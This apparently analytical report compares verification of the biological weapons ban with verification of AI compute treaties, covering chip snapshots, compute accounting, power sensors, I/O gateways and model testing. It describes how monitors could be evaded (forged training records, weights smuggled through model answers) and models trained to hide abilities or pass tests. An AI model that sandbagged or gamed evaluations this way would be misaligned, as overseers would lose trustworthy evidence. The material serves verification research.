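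The process broke down over military laboratories, which the United States and Britain most wanted to see. The 1992 agreement had left the rules for visiting them to later talks. Russia insisted on strict reciprocity, including access to American facilities in other countries, and the three governments never agreed on terms. The Western governments also needed Yeltsin's help securing nuclear weapons, so they were reluctant to confront Russia publicly. No visits took place after early 1994, and the talks had ended about two years later. Foreign inspectors have never entered the main Russian military laboratories. The US State Department has concluded in recent annual reports that Russia still has an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

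### Twenty-one possible measures

While the three powers negotiated, a larger number of governments asked what an international inspectorate could do. The convention's 1991 review conference set up a group of experts, known as VEREX, to examine possible verification measures from a scientific and technical standpoint. VEREX met four times in 1992 and 1993 under the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth and identified 21 measures. The final column of the table below gives the main difficulty with each group of measures.

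| Type of measure | Measures | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information (6) | Monitoring publications; monitoring legislation; data on production and trade; information-sharing between governments; exchange visits between scientists; declarations | A cheating state can leave out what matters |
| Observing from a distance (3) | Satellites; aircraft; sensors on the ground | Buildings reveal little about the biology inside |
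| Inspecting from outside a site (3) | Sampling nearby; observation; auditing records | A well-contained laboratory releases almost nothing |
| Inspecting inside a site (7) | Exchange visits; interviews; visual inspection; identifying key equipment; auditing records; sampling; medical examinations | Most findings have a lawful explanation, and the access exposes other secrets |
| Continuous monitoring of a site (2) | Instruments; resident inspectors | Costly, and useful only at known sites |

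The experts assessed how much information each measure would yield, whether it could distinguish forbidden from permitted work, what it would cost, and how it would affect research and commercial secrets. They concluded that no single measure could reliably make that distinction, but that some combinations would be more useful. For example, inspectors can compare a sample with what a site has declared. Plague bacteria in the sample prove little if a laboratory has declared research on plague, but they are a serious discrepancy if a plant has declared only yeast production.

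VEREX had no mandate to decide how much confidence would be enough. Supporters of verification could cite its finding that the measures would increase transparency, and opponents could cite its finding that none was conclusive.

### The draft protocol and why Washington rejected it

Negotiations on a legally binding protocol began in 1995, again under Tóth. By early 2001 the delegates had a 343-page text, full of brackets around disputed words, and Tóth replaced it with a 218-page compromise. Under the compromise, members would have declared their biodefence programmes, high-security laboratories, vaccine plants and certain other facilities to a new international organisation. It would have made short visits to randomly selected declared sites and asked for clarification where a declaration looked wrong. A member that suspected a serious breach could have requested an investigation of a facility,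 an alleged attack or an unusual outbreak of disease.

On 25 July 2001, Ambassador Donald Mahley told the negotiators that the United States would not accept the draft protocol even with changes. Rissanen (2001), in *United States Rejects Protocol*, called this a double rejection because the United States rejected both the text and further efforts to negotiate such an agreement. The talks collapsed (Whitehair and Brugger, *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*).

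The *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) sets out the American case in detail. The United States alone had thousands of facilities that could make a weapon, perhaps tens of thousands, and they opened, closed and moved too often for any inventory to stay accurate. Mahley contrasted this with chemical weapons, whose ingredients come from a limited number of plants with recognisable equipment for handling toxic and corrosive materials. An undeclared chemical plant of that kind is suspicious in itself, but almost any sizeable biological facility could be converted to weapons work.

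Mahley concluded that, under the draft, countries would declare an almost random selection of relevant sites and inspectors would visit a random selection of those. Suppose that a country has 10,000 relevant sites, declares 200 and receives ten visits a year. A relevant site picked at random would have a 0.1% chance of being visited each year. If the government did its secret work at an undeclared site, that site would have no chance of a routine visit. Mahley added that most visits would go to countries with large biological industries, which were the least likely to be cheating.

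American officials had considered the most extensive inspections physically possible and concluded that even these would not produce accurate or complete information. Visits could also let a competitor infer a plant's costs and markets from its capacity and layout. Exposing biodefence work was a greater worry, because the United States had the largest declared programme. Narrow declarations would let a cheat hide in facilities that it did not have to declare, while comprehensive ones would expose sensitive defensive work. If a company used its right to cover equipment during a visit, rivals could treat that as a sign of guilt.

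Mahley also objected to other governments' demands. Some wanted members of the protocol to dissolve their separate export-control groups, which Washington regarded as one of its best tools against the spread of biological weapons. Others wanted to define terms in the convention, which could have narrowed a ban that its drafters had deliberately left open-ended.

### What the protocol's defenders answered

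Defenders of the draft compared it with the existing convention, which provided for no inspections. Two weeks before the rejection, James Leonard, a former American disarmament ambassador, told Congress that completing the protocol would improve American security despite its clear imperfections, according to the introduction to Mahley's testimony, *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2001). On this view, Mahley had judged the draft by a standard of detection that no biological weapons treaty could meet.

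They also argued that random visits were meant to give governments a reason to declare accurately, a more modest aim than finding weapons, and that investigations would deal with specific suspicions. A duty to declare also makes some cheating easier to prove. If an intelligence agency found an undeclared high-security laboratory, the government responsible for the laboratory would already be in breach, and nobody would have to prove what the scientists intended. But this applies only to the kinds of facility that states must declare, and Mahley complained that much relevant work took place elsewhere.

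Washington objected that the visits were both too weak to catch anyone and too intrusive to accept. Some critics called this a contradiction, but the two objections are consistent, since a visitor can learn how a company makes its vaccine without learning anything about weapons. A better criticism is that Washington had helped to weaken the visits. Mahley acknowledged that the biodefence provisions included several elements that the United States had demanded. Each extra protection for the inspected state made the visits less informative, and Washington then rejected them partly because they would reveal too little.

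Experiments could have reduced the uncertainty about whether visits would expose important secrets. Britain held practice inspections at its own biological facilities in the 1990s, and its officials reported that staff could protect commercial information by controlling what inspectors saw. Visits by an unfriendly government's experts would have been a harder test, and the protocol's negotiators never had results from a full trial that both sides could accept.

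In September 2001, *The New York Times* revealed several secret American biodefence projects. In one, a Pentagon agency had bought ordinary commercial equipment and built a small plant in Nevada to see what such a facility would look like to intelligence services. The plant produced a harmless relative of anthrax. The experiment supported Mahley's point that a small plant does not stand out. It also gave other governments a reason to suspect that Washington had rejected inspections in order to protect such work. If Russia had built the same plant, American analysts would probably not have accepted Russia's assurance that it was defensive.

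### The present talks

After the negotiators failed, the convention had only an annual exchange of information, which many members do not complete, and meetings at which governments discussed almost everything except verification. The 2022 review conference created a working group on strengthening the convention and gave it sixty working days over four years to cover seven topics, including verification. The group works by consensus, so any member can block its report.

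CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that by the end of the group's August 2026 session, delegates had agreed on 93.5% of the draft report, formally or in informal talks. The figure was about 75% in February. The percentage overstates how close they were to agreement, because the remaining text contained the hardest disputes and no paragraph is final until delegates agree to the whole report. On the first day in August, delegations refused to confirm several passages they had accepted informally. The group's Brazilian chair sent them home early and told them to consider whether they wanted to be serious.

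The draft report would have the 2027 review conference set up another working group to discuss compliance and verification, so adopting it would not create inspections. Members have long disagreed about whether all verification measures must be legally binding. Some governments argue that only binding measures would be effective, while others want to combine them with voluntary ones. In August the United States questioned the words "legally binding" in the draft, and the diplomat leading the talks on verification still listed the issue as a challenge on the session's second-to-last day.

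Delegates also disagreed about what to verify. In February the United States wanted to limit the discussion to the articles that ban biological weapons and require their destruction, while others wanted to cover every article, including the promise to share peaceful technology. A compromise in August drew on the wording of the ban. According to a United Nations transcript, the proposed topics were prohibited activities, agents and toxins and their quantities, and equipment and means of delivery. Delegates approved almost all of the passage listing these topics.

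Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that the process "risks imploding" without an agreement. The group still had not adopted its report when it opened its final session, scheduled for 7 to 11 December. In a video message on the opening day, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged delegates to reach consensus that week, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*. He also noted that the convention has no means of verifying compliance, as The Brussels Times reported in *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

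Some governments hope AI will help with the detection problem. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that the United States would pioneer an AI system to verify the convention. A session that the American and German governments held for delegates in August 2026 was more cautious. The UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026) lists the session as covering both near-term uses of AI and longer-term uses that must wait for more mature models and better data. Better analysis might pick out an odd pattern of purchases or publications, but the convention has no inspectors to investigate it.

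### Was it biology or politics?

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, whose work Daley applies to AI, offer the most systematic version of the argument that biology is inherently hard to verify. They classify technologies by distinguishability, which is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, and integration, which is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When military and civilian uses look alike, inspectors need closer access. If the technology is also widespread, that access reveals more secrets unrelated to the treaty.

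Vaynman and Volpe applied this scheme to 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry them. Agreements were most feasible for technologies that were easy to distinguish and had few uses, such as intercontinental missiles from the 1970s onwards. Nuclear technology is hard to distinguish but has few uses, so states could accept close inspection of reactors without exposing the rest of their armed forces. Cyber weapons, drones and modern biotechnology are hard to distinguish and widespread. Arms control has mostly failed for that group, and the main exception, the Biological Weapons Convention, has no verification.

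Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, describe the bargaining problem behind this pattern. Monitoring has to reveal enough to assure one state that the other is complying, but not so much that it endangers the state under inspection. If *a* is the least access that would reassure the verifying state and *b* is the most that the inspected state can safely allow, a verified agreement is possible only when:

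*a* ≤ *b*

Verifying the number of missiles in fixed silos requires little access, because satellites can count them, and a country can safely allow a fairly large amount, because a silo's location gives away little else. Verifying a ban on biological weapons requires much more access, since a fermenter may be making beer, vaccine or a weapon. Yet countries can safely allow only a little, because a vaccine plant contains trade secrets and a biodefence laboratory's files may show which diseases the country cannot yet treat. Mahley went further and claimed that no physically possible amount of access would be enough.

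The political explanation starts from the fact that the Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors, even though chemistry, like biology, is used throughout civilian industry and many chemicals have both peaceful and military uses. Vaynman and Volpe attribute the inspections partly to the narrow military role of chemical weapons, but biological weapons have a narrow military role too. Mahley's distinction, that chemical production at a militarily useful scale needs more recognisable plants than biological production does, is more convincing. But this is a difference of degree, and it does not explain why states have never agreed to inspect the largest biological plants.

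Several governments also had aims that had little to do with detection. Some wanted to end export controls, and others seemed content to prolong the talks. Even if the United States had stayed, the talks might have stalled over those demands. In August 2026 delegates were still arguing about trade sanctions, outside donors and the powers of the annual meeting. Daley accepts that ordinary political disputes helped defeat the protocol, and thinks the nature of the technology made them harder to resolve.

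The Soviet case suggests that each explanation applies best to programmes of a different size. A programme with huge fermenters, explosive test chambers and tens of thousands of staff left signs that experts noticed within days of getting inside. An inspectorate with a right of access could have made such a programme harder to run, even if its findings had needed interpretation. The nature of biology explains why no inspectorate could have ruled out weapons work by a few scientists in an ordinary laboratory. Governments ended up with no checks because they asked for confidence about programmes of every size.

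The convention has had some value even without verification. CBW Events points out that biological weapons have not spread as widely as many people feared, and gives the convention much of the credit. The convention's effect is hard to measure because states have other reasons to avoid these weapons, which are unreliable in battle and can infect the attacker's own side. AI offers large commercial and military benefits, so states would have less reason of their own to comply with an unverified ban on it.

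### Fermenters, silos and data centres

Daley places advanced AI computing somewhere between missile silos and fermenters. Its parts differ so much, however, that they need separate answers.

| Part of the AI problem | Closer to | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Where a large data centre is | Silo | It needs a conspicuous supply of power and cooling |
| How many chips a state has | Silo | Few firms make them, and chips do not multiply |
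| What a large data centre computes | Fermenter | The same chips can train a forbidden model or a permitted one |
| Who has a model's weights | Fermenter | A copy is as good as the original, like a sample of bacteria |
| Altering or running a model on a few machines | Fermenter | The equipment is ordinary and easy to house |
| How people use a model | Fermenter | The same output can serve research or an attack |

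Hardware is therefore the part of AI that most resembles silos. Mahley put the number of relevant biological sites in one country in the thousands or tens of thousands, whereas the estimate given earlier allows for at most about 1,300 data centres of around 10 megawatts in the whole world. Inspectors could visit every declared site of that size, so they would not need the random selection that Mahley criticised. Biology also has no equivalent of the chip count, because a laboratory can grow tonnes of bacteria from one vial, while a state that wants a thousand more advanced chips must make them or get them from someone who does.

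But inspectors who find a silo can be almost certain what it is for, whereas the same cluster in a data centre may serve a chatbot company, a hospital and an intelligence agency. Daley warns that inspectors who wanted to check a training run could also learn how fast a state can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national-security work. The protocol faced the same conflict between *a* and *b*. A better compromise may be possible for AI, because a machine can sometimes check a computation and report only the verdict, while a person walking through a vaccine plant cannot avoid seeing more than the inspection requires.

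An AI agreement can also avoid defining what it bans by purpose, as the convention does, by limiting training computation. But governments will ask for exemptions, and one for defensive research would be the most dangerous. A state might want to build a forbidden hacking model to test its own networks, just as the Pentagon built its plant in Nevada. Its rival would again have to judge the builder's intentions.

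The biological precedent is more discouraging for rules about models, small-scale work and conduct. Using a model to find software flaws can be defensive or offensive, depending on whether the person then fixes the flaws or exploits them. A state could accept inspectors in all its large data centres and still be unable to reassure its rival about this kind of activity.

The classification can also change. In the early 1960s, Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites, and a proposed freeze on missiles failed in 1964 partly because telling them apart would have required inspections. By the early 1970s the missiles stood in silos and the space rockets had grown larger, so satellites could distinguish them. Satellites became harder to classify, because spacecraft that could dock with another satellite to repair it could also disable it. AI could change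 in either direction. The restricted wiring described earlier would make a forbidden cluster easier to recognise. But if developers learn to train leading models across many small sites, even forbidden hardware will become hard to tell from permitted hardware, as is already the case with fermenters.

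## Checking what declared data centres are used for

After counting the chips in a known data centre, inspectors still have to establish that the declared jobs ran as described and that the chips ran no other large job. Only a cap on the number of chips can be verified without these checks. The owner writes the site's logs, so inspectors have to check them against something the owner cannot easily alter.

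### Repeating part of a training run

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) sets out an early four-step scheme that later proposals build on.

1. At random moments, software built into each AI chip copies the model weights in the chip's memory. It also computes a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the copy and stores the hash where the owner cannot edit it.
2. The owner keeps a training record. This contains the settings, the training data in the order used, and checkpoints, which are copies of the full weights saved at intervals.
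3. Inspectors pick chips at random, read the hashes, and ask the owner for the training record behind each one.
4. Inspectors re-run a sample of the segments between checkpoints and see whether each segment ends close to the next saved checkpoint.

Developers split a large model over many chips, so a copy taken from one chip holds only a fragment of the weights. But even a fragment contains millions of numbers or more, and a different training run would almost never produce the same numbers. The copying has to happen at random moments because an owner who knew the schedule could briefly load other weights.

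To protect the owner's secrets, Shavit proposes doing the re-running in a "trusted cluster", a small set of chips that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The inspectors learn only whether the checks succeeded.

Sampling reduces the computation needed to check a record. Suppose the owner has falsified 300 of a record's 10,000 segments, and an inspector re-runs a random 1% of them all. If the segments are independent, the inspector has about a 95% chance of catching at least one false segment. The odds are about the same when an inspector checks 300 serial numbers at a site where 1% of the chips are missing. Re-running 1% of the segments takes 1% of the original computation, so 100 H100s could keep up with a site that has 10,000 H100s.

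With the same sample, an inspector would have only a 1% chance of catching a record with a single false segment, such as a record that presents two separate runs as one. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend checking every segment with tests that need little compute, and fully re-running a few.

Inspectors also need to handle some of the chips, because an owner with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's security features. Most such attacks leave visible damage. Shavit calculates how many chips inspectors would have to examine each year to have a 90% chance of catching a forbidden run, if the owner has 100,000 H100s and each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average:

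| Size of the training run (FLOP) | Chips to inspect each year |
|---|---|
| 3 × 10^23 (GPT-3, 2020) | 24,300 |
| 2.6 × 10^24 (PaLM, 2022) | 2,980 |
| 10^25 | 771 |
| 1.3 × 10^26 | 60 |

Smaller runs leave snapshots on fewer chips, so finding them takes more inspections. The same method gives about 7,600 inspections a year for the strictest proposed limit, 10^24 FLOP. These figures apply only to runs that reach twice the stated size, since a chip is unlikely to take a snapshot just after a run crosses the limit. Shavit estimated that 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA employed in 2021, could check for runs of 10^25 FLOP worldwide. That estimate assumed a global stock of chips equivalent to 30 million H100s, which the actual stock probably passed during 2026.

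Forged records are the scheme's unsolved problem. Re-running a segment shows that the record leads to the claimed weights, but an owner might be able to construct a second, innocent-looking record that leads to the same weights. A government might even use more computation on the forgery than on the forbidden run. Shavit found no method that provably rules out such forgery and left it for later research.

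Baker and colleagues list constraints that would make forgery harder. The agreement could require owners to start from verifiably random weights and train on the data in a verifiably random order. Inspectors could also test whether each checkpoint has memorised the data that the model supposedly saw last, as real checkpoints tend to do. Researchers have run only a few experiments on these defences. The random-order requirement also fails when a model generates its own data during training, because the owner cannot shuffle that data in advance. This is a serious gap because developers of reasoning models rely heavily on this kind of training.

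### Adding up the computation

Re-running tests the work that an owner declares. To find work that the owner left out, inspectors can use the balance between declared work and machine capacity that Baker and colleagues call compute accounting. The simplest version counts the hours for which chips were active and asks how many of them the declared work explains:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × share of full speed achieved)

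The share of full speed is the hardest part to estimate, because it can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the job, the hardware and the engineers' skill. Suppose 10,000 H100s are active for 30 days and the owner declares 1.04 × 10^25 operations. At 40% of full speed, this work takes all 30 days. If the engineers have secretly reached 50%, it takes only 24. In the other six days they could perform 2.6 × 10^24 operations, well over the strictest limit on a training run.

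Inspectors can close this gap by assuming the highest plausible efficiency. But if they assume 50%, an honest owner who runs at 40% will be unable to explain a fifth of the chip-hours. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifying state could help such an owner become more efficient. This would reduce false alarms but give technical help to a rival.

A second version estimates the number of operations from the chips' electricity use. The energy needed per operation varies with the type of arithmetic, the amount of data moved to and from memory, and the temperature. Chips also repeat some calculations during training because that is faster than fetching the stored results, so they perform more operations than the model strictly requires. The agreement would have to cap the difference. A third version compares the pattern of a chip's power use over time with the pattern the declared job should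 produce.

An owner could also overstate the work it declares, for instance by listing work that nobody did. Inspectors can check for duplicate entries fairly easily, but Baker and colleagues expect purposeless calculations in the code to be harder to spot.

The precision inspectors need depends on how much computing power the owner has, as well as on the limit. OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents could perform about 2 × 10^28 operations in a year at 40% of full speed. A 5% error in accounting for those operations would be enough to hide a run of 10^27 FLOP, the loosest of the proposed limits. Inspectors would have to account for each site and month separately and look for small discrepancies that recur.

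### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues group the possible checks into six layers, three that use technology and three that rely on people. In principle, each layer, if complete, could verify all four of their subgoals on its own.

| Layer | What it observes | Whom the parties must trust | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The code and data on the chip | The chip's designer and manufacturer | Some features are on sale, but probably not secure enough against a state |
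| Network taps | Data passing between chips or servers | The makers of the taps, which both sides vet | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware, and the analysis is unsolved |
| Analog sensors | Power use, temperature, electromagnetic signals | The makers of the sensors, and the operators of the cluster that re-runs declared work | Basic sensors exist, but inferring computation from them is unsolved |
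| Whistleblower programmes | What staff choose to report | Staff to come forward, and inspectors to protect them | Could start soon, with uncertain results |
| Interviews | What staff reveal, including contradictions | Inspectors to keep to the agreed questions | Could start soon, with uncertain results |
| National intelligence | Whatever agents, intercepts and hacking can reach | The agency, if other countries are to accept its findings | Already in use, with uncertain results |

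The layers support each other. A state that tampers with its chips, for example, needs engineers to do it, and one of them might talk. But some layers share weaknesses. Taps and sensors both depend on trusted chips to analyse what they collect, so a flaw in those chips would weaken both. Whistleblower programmes and interviews can both fail if the staff are few and loyal.

Chips can provide the most detailed evidence. This relies on secure boot, which allows a chip to start only with approved system software. That software could sign a certificate for every job, recording which code and data produced which model. A stronger version would prevent chips from running without regular confirmation that their owner was complying. This would also restrict chips in hidden sites, but whoever issued the confirmations could shut down a rival's data centres, so Baker and colleagues discuss requiring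 several parties to approve any shutdown.

These features are difficult to trust when the chip's maker or owner may be an opponent. China would have to trust Nvidia's designs, and the United States Huawei's. The security record is also poor. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across its own and its competitor AMD's technologies of this kind. Owners usually cannot repair a flaw in the hardware itself, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion.

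New chip features would also take years to develop and spread. Ansari cites an estimate that chips able to meter their own computation securely would take 18 months to four years to develop, then four more years to become common enough. The H100 already has counters that record its operations, but Nvidia built them for debugging, and software on the machine can access them. Ansari concludes more generally that the hardware mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least mature.

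Network taps avoid having to trust the AI chip, because they are separate devices that both sides can design, scan and take apart. Taps on the links between individual chips would capture the most, but those links carry terabytes per second and, on Nvidia's machines, use proprietary technology. Taps between servers are easier to install but miss more. Even there, the data would fill a one-terabyte drive in about ten seconds, so a tap could keep only random samples. Nobody has yet worked out how to prove from such samples that a cluster ran only the declared program.

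### Measuring the current

Analog sensors are the simplest of the three technical layers to add to existing machines, and the evidence for them has improved recently. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of its current. Kimpson trained a statistical model on recordings of three permitted activities (reading prompts, generating answers and idling), then used it to flag any stretch of current that looked different.

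The method's main advantage is that it needs no examples of forbidden work. Kimpson describes two earlier studies from 2026 whose detectors learned from labelled examples of training. They recognised training with 97% and 98% accuracy, but did worse against some disguises that were not in those examples. Detection fell to 43% in one study and to between 48% and 88% in the other, where an additional test restored it to at least 98%.

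Kimpson's detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained training, including those where the training was disguised in one of five ways. In a continuous trial, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared work, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

At that rate, a site with 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour, but the rate is very uncertain because it is based on a single alarm. A large hidden run would set off alarms on thousands of chips at once, so inspectors might be able to ignore scattered ones. Nobody has tested this on a cluster. Kimpson used one chip and a model with 168 million weights, thousands of times smaller than a leading one. Kimpson also did not test the detector against an operator who adapts the disguise to it.

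The recordings of permitted work are the weak point. If they omit a permitted activity, the detector usually raises constant alarms, so inspectors know something is wrong. If the operator secretly trains a model while inspectors make the recordings, the detector can learn to accept training and then miss hidden runs without any sign of failure. Inspectors would therefore need another way to know what the chips were doing on the day of the recording.

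The method is also better suited to data centres declared for answering users' questions, where any training is suspicious, than to those declared for training. At a training site, inspectors would have to use the current to distinguish a permitted run from a forbidden one, which Kimpson did not attempt. They would still depend on re-running the training record.

### Fingerprinting everything that leaves a cluster

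Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose monitoring the data that enters and leaves a data centre instead of monitoring its chips. A gateway on every external cable would hash all of this data, and the verifying state would receive only the hashes. Later it would pick some at random, and the inspected state would have to produce the original data in a secure facility, where trusted equipment would repeat the computation and check that the hashes match. If 0.1% of the records were false, 3,200 such challenges would have a 96% chance of exposing at least one, however much data the site had sent.

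The design lets each side check the other's equipment with passive splitters, so it does not need a processor that both sides trust. The splitters, which have no software for either side to corrupt, divide the light in an optical fibre and send a copy of the signal to each party. The inspected state can thus confirm that only hashes reach its rival, and the verifying state can confirm that nobody has altered them.

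The gateway also has to stop the owner from hiding messages in the technical labels attached to each packet of data. Some of these labels must be unpredictable for security reasons, so the gateway overwrites them with random numbers. Each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two so that neither side can control the result. The gateway releases packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing carries less information.

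Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, for a site with 100,000 chips, the inspected state would have to keep up to 1,260 petabytes of data a year, on hard drives costing about €22.5 million. That is affordable, at less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre, and the estimate deliberately assumes that the site packages its answers wastefully. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

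Nobody has yet built the complete device or tested it against people trying to defeat it. The only test so far is a software simulation that handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical cable at the edge of a data centre carries 100,000. Most of the components exist separately, and the German stock exchange already uses comparable taps to record the timing of trades.

Three types of leak would remain: the timing and order of packets, information hidden in a model's answers, and faked equipment failures. The answers are by far the largest problem, because repeating a computation does not always give the same result, so inspectors have to tolerate small differences. In the worst case that Cankaya and colleagues consider, a one-terabyte model could be smuggled out this way in under three days. Software that makes answers exactly repeatable would shrink the leak, and the Chinese company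 DeepSeek published such software for one of its leading models in 2026.

The gateway also has to be the only way for data to leave, so inspectors would need to rule out radio links and other hidden connections. Even then, it is meant to trap the results of a forbidden run inside the building and would not prevent the run itself. This would work better for a file of weights than for a short list of software flaws found by a hidden model. Cankaya and colleagues therefore want other checks on what the chips do, including taps inside the cluster.

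### Separating the answer from the secrets

All these methods collect information beyond whether a state is complying. Daley argues that an agreement should meet a requirement he calls filterability. The signal that shows compliance must be technically and institutionally separable from everything else, and a promise by inspectors to ignore the rest would not be enough. The inspected state must also be able to verify what inspectors collected, kept and disclosed.

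Hashes can reveal the data they were computed from, so designers have to test for leaks. Nobody can run a hash backwards to recover the original data. But if each hash covered a single word of a model's answer, the verifying state could hash all of the roughly 200,000 words and word fragments in the model's vocabulary and look for a match. To prevent this, Cankaya and colleagues recommend that each hash cover a stretch of text long enough that there are too many possibilities to try.

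It is harder to limit what a rival can infer from legitimate results. Daley points out that a series of compliance reports might reveal how often a laboratory starts new experiments, and that gaps in chip availability might show how reliable a country's computing is. An intelligence agency could combine these clues with satellite images, hiring records and power data. It could also store the reports and analyse them years later with better AI, so the inspected state has to consider what its rival may learn in future as well as what it can learn now.

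Harack (2026) is more optimistic, arguing in *AI Verification* that new tools could make AI governance credible without forcing states or companies to expose their secrets. Daley himself provides some support for this. He cites research that measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, and he accepts that cryptography can limit what a particular exchange reveals. But those results cover single channels under stated assumptions, whereas an intelligence agency would combine many. Daley considers it a conjecture that monitoring advanced computing could keep the verification signal separate from the secrets when the opponent is a state.

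Governments could reduce the leakage by reporting less often. A quarterly verdict would reveal much less about a laboratory's schedule than a daily one. However, if a forbidden run took a month, the quarterly verdict might arrive two months after someone had copied the finished weights.

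## What tests of a rival's model can show

Inspectors with a complete account of a data centre's work would know only which models it produced. Someone would still have to test those models to learn whether they keep within agreed limits. In an evaluation, a tester gives a model a task, records what it does and scores the result, often thousands of times. If the inspected state has handed over the right model with all its instructions, filters and tools, which is hard to prove, some test results would be conclusive, but others would be much weaker evidence than they seem.

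### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A claim about a model's capability concerns the most it can do for someone who tries hard to make it succeed, while a claim about its tendency, or propensity, concerns what it does in ordinary use. A chatbot that could help make a nerve agent but refuses every request to do so has the capability without the tendency. Companies' safety tests mostly measure tendency. *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, defines such a test as a measure of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm.

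A model that completes a task in a test has shown that it can do it, but a failed test is much weaker evidence that it can't. The tester may have phrased the task badly, allowed too little time or left out a tool that a real attacker would have. The developer may also have trained the model to do badly. A claim that a model cannot do something is therefore a claim of absence, like the claim that a country has no hidden data centre, and the strength of the evidence for it depends on how thoroughly someone has looked.

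With enough access, testers can examine versions of a system without its safety guardrails. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside inspection of AI companies, that this is necessary to estimate an upper limit on the system's risks. Testers can also retrain a model to bring out what it can do. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues tried this in 2024 on models they had trained to hide an ability. Retraining on a few good examples of the task was often enough to restore the ability in full. Their models were far smaller than today's leading ones, and the method needs an expert to supply the examples.

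A careful finding that a model cannot do a task would include how hard the testers tried, for instance that ten specialists with full access worked for six weeks without getting the model to do it. The finding would be stronger if the model had also failed at much easier tasks, since a model that cannot exploit a well-known flaw in old software is unlikely to defeat a modern defence. That argument worked better for earlier models than for today's, which can do most of the easy tasks.

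Tests of a model's tendencies can show that it rarely does something forbidden, but no number of good results can show that it never does.

A tester must also know what to measure, and for some of the most serious risks nobody does yet. Cotra (2026) observes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system would try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on tests of this kind, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training made the models safer or just better at the tests. Cotra, who works at the American nonprofit evaluator METR, thinks companies' safety claims are still too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. A treaty could define its terms more precisely, but a precise definition might miss the danger. Baker and colleagues note that verifying that a score is below an agreed limit doesn't show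 that the limit addresses the concern that led governments to set it.

### Ten thousand clean trials

Suppose that a model does something forbidden in a share *p* of its uses, and that a tester runs *n* independent trials. The chance that every trial is clean is:

(1 − *p*)^*n*

The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one that would produce such a result only 5% of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives, for small *p*:

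*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Under the statistical rule of three, a tester who sees no failures in *n* trials can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. The table applies this rule to a model that answers 10 million requests a day.

| Trials without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3,000 |
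| 1 million | 0.0003% | 30 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 1 |

A tester who has seen no failures in 10,000 trials cannot rule out 3,000 failures a day, though the true rate may be far lower, or zero. Failures at that rate would matter a great deal if each one helped somebody with a biological weapon.

A tester can run many trials quickly if each one is short. At 100 short requests a second, a tester would finish 30 million in three and a half days, if a computer could score the answers. Trials of AI agents take much longer. If each task lasted an hour, 10,000 copies of the model would take about four months to complete 30 million.

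The rule also gives less assurance if the trials resemble each other. A tester who writes 50 requests and rewords each 200 times has 10,000 trials, but if the model treats all versions of a request alike, they provide only as much evidence as 50 trials. The highest plausible failure rate is then about 6%. Varying the trials more leaves fewer of each kind. If the tester divides 10,000 trials equally among 100 languages, each language gets 100 trials, and the failure rate in any one of them could be as high as 3%.

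Finally, the rule describes an average over many uses, but people who want forbidden help will rephrase a request until something works. A low failure rate on ordinary traffic is weak evidence of how long the safeguards would hold against them, so testers also need specialists to attack the model.

### Two assumptions that a rival can break

To draw conclusions about the rival's conduct from a clean test, the verifying state has to assume that the tests resemble the model's real use and that the model behaves the same way in both. Neither assumption is ever quite true, even for an honest developer. Testers may write short questions in English while customers hold long conversations in Hindi, or they may test a chatbot that businesses have since connected to their payment systems. But an honest developer wants to find failures so that it can correct them, and will try to make its tests realistic.

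A rival with something to hide could prepare its model to pass the tests, since it built the model, knows what the treaty forbids, and may know roughly what the testers will ask. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to work in secure environments where the audited company cannot watch or influence the tests, partly to prevent it from preparing its model for particular questions. Preventing this is harder under a treaty, because both governments must agree on the tests. They could agree on a very large pool of tasks from which the tester draws at random, or on a method for writing new ones.

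Volkswagen broke the second assumption on a large scale. About 11 million of its diesel cars had software that detected the standard laboratory test for exhaust fumes and turned the pollution controls fully on only during that test. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Repeating the laboratory test, however many times, would not have revealed this. Researchers at West Virginia University uncovered the problem by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads, and American regulators made the deception public in 2015.

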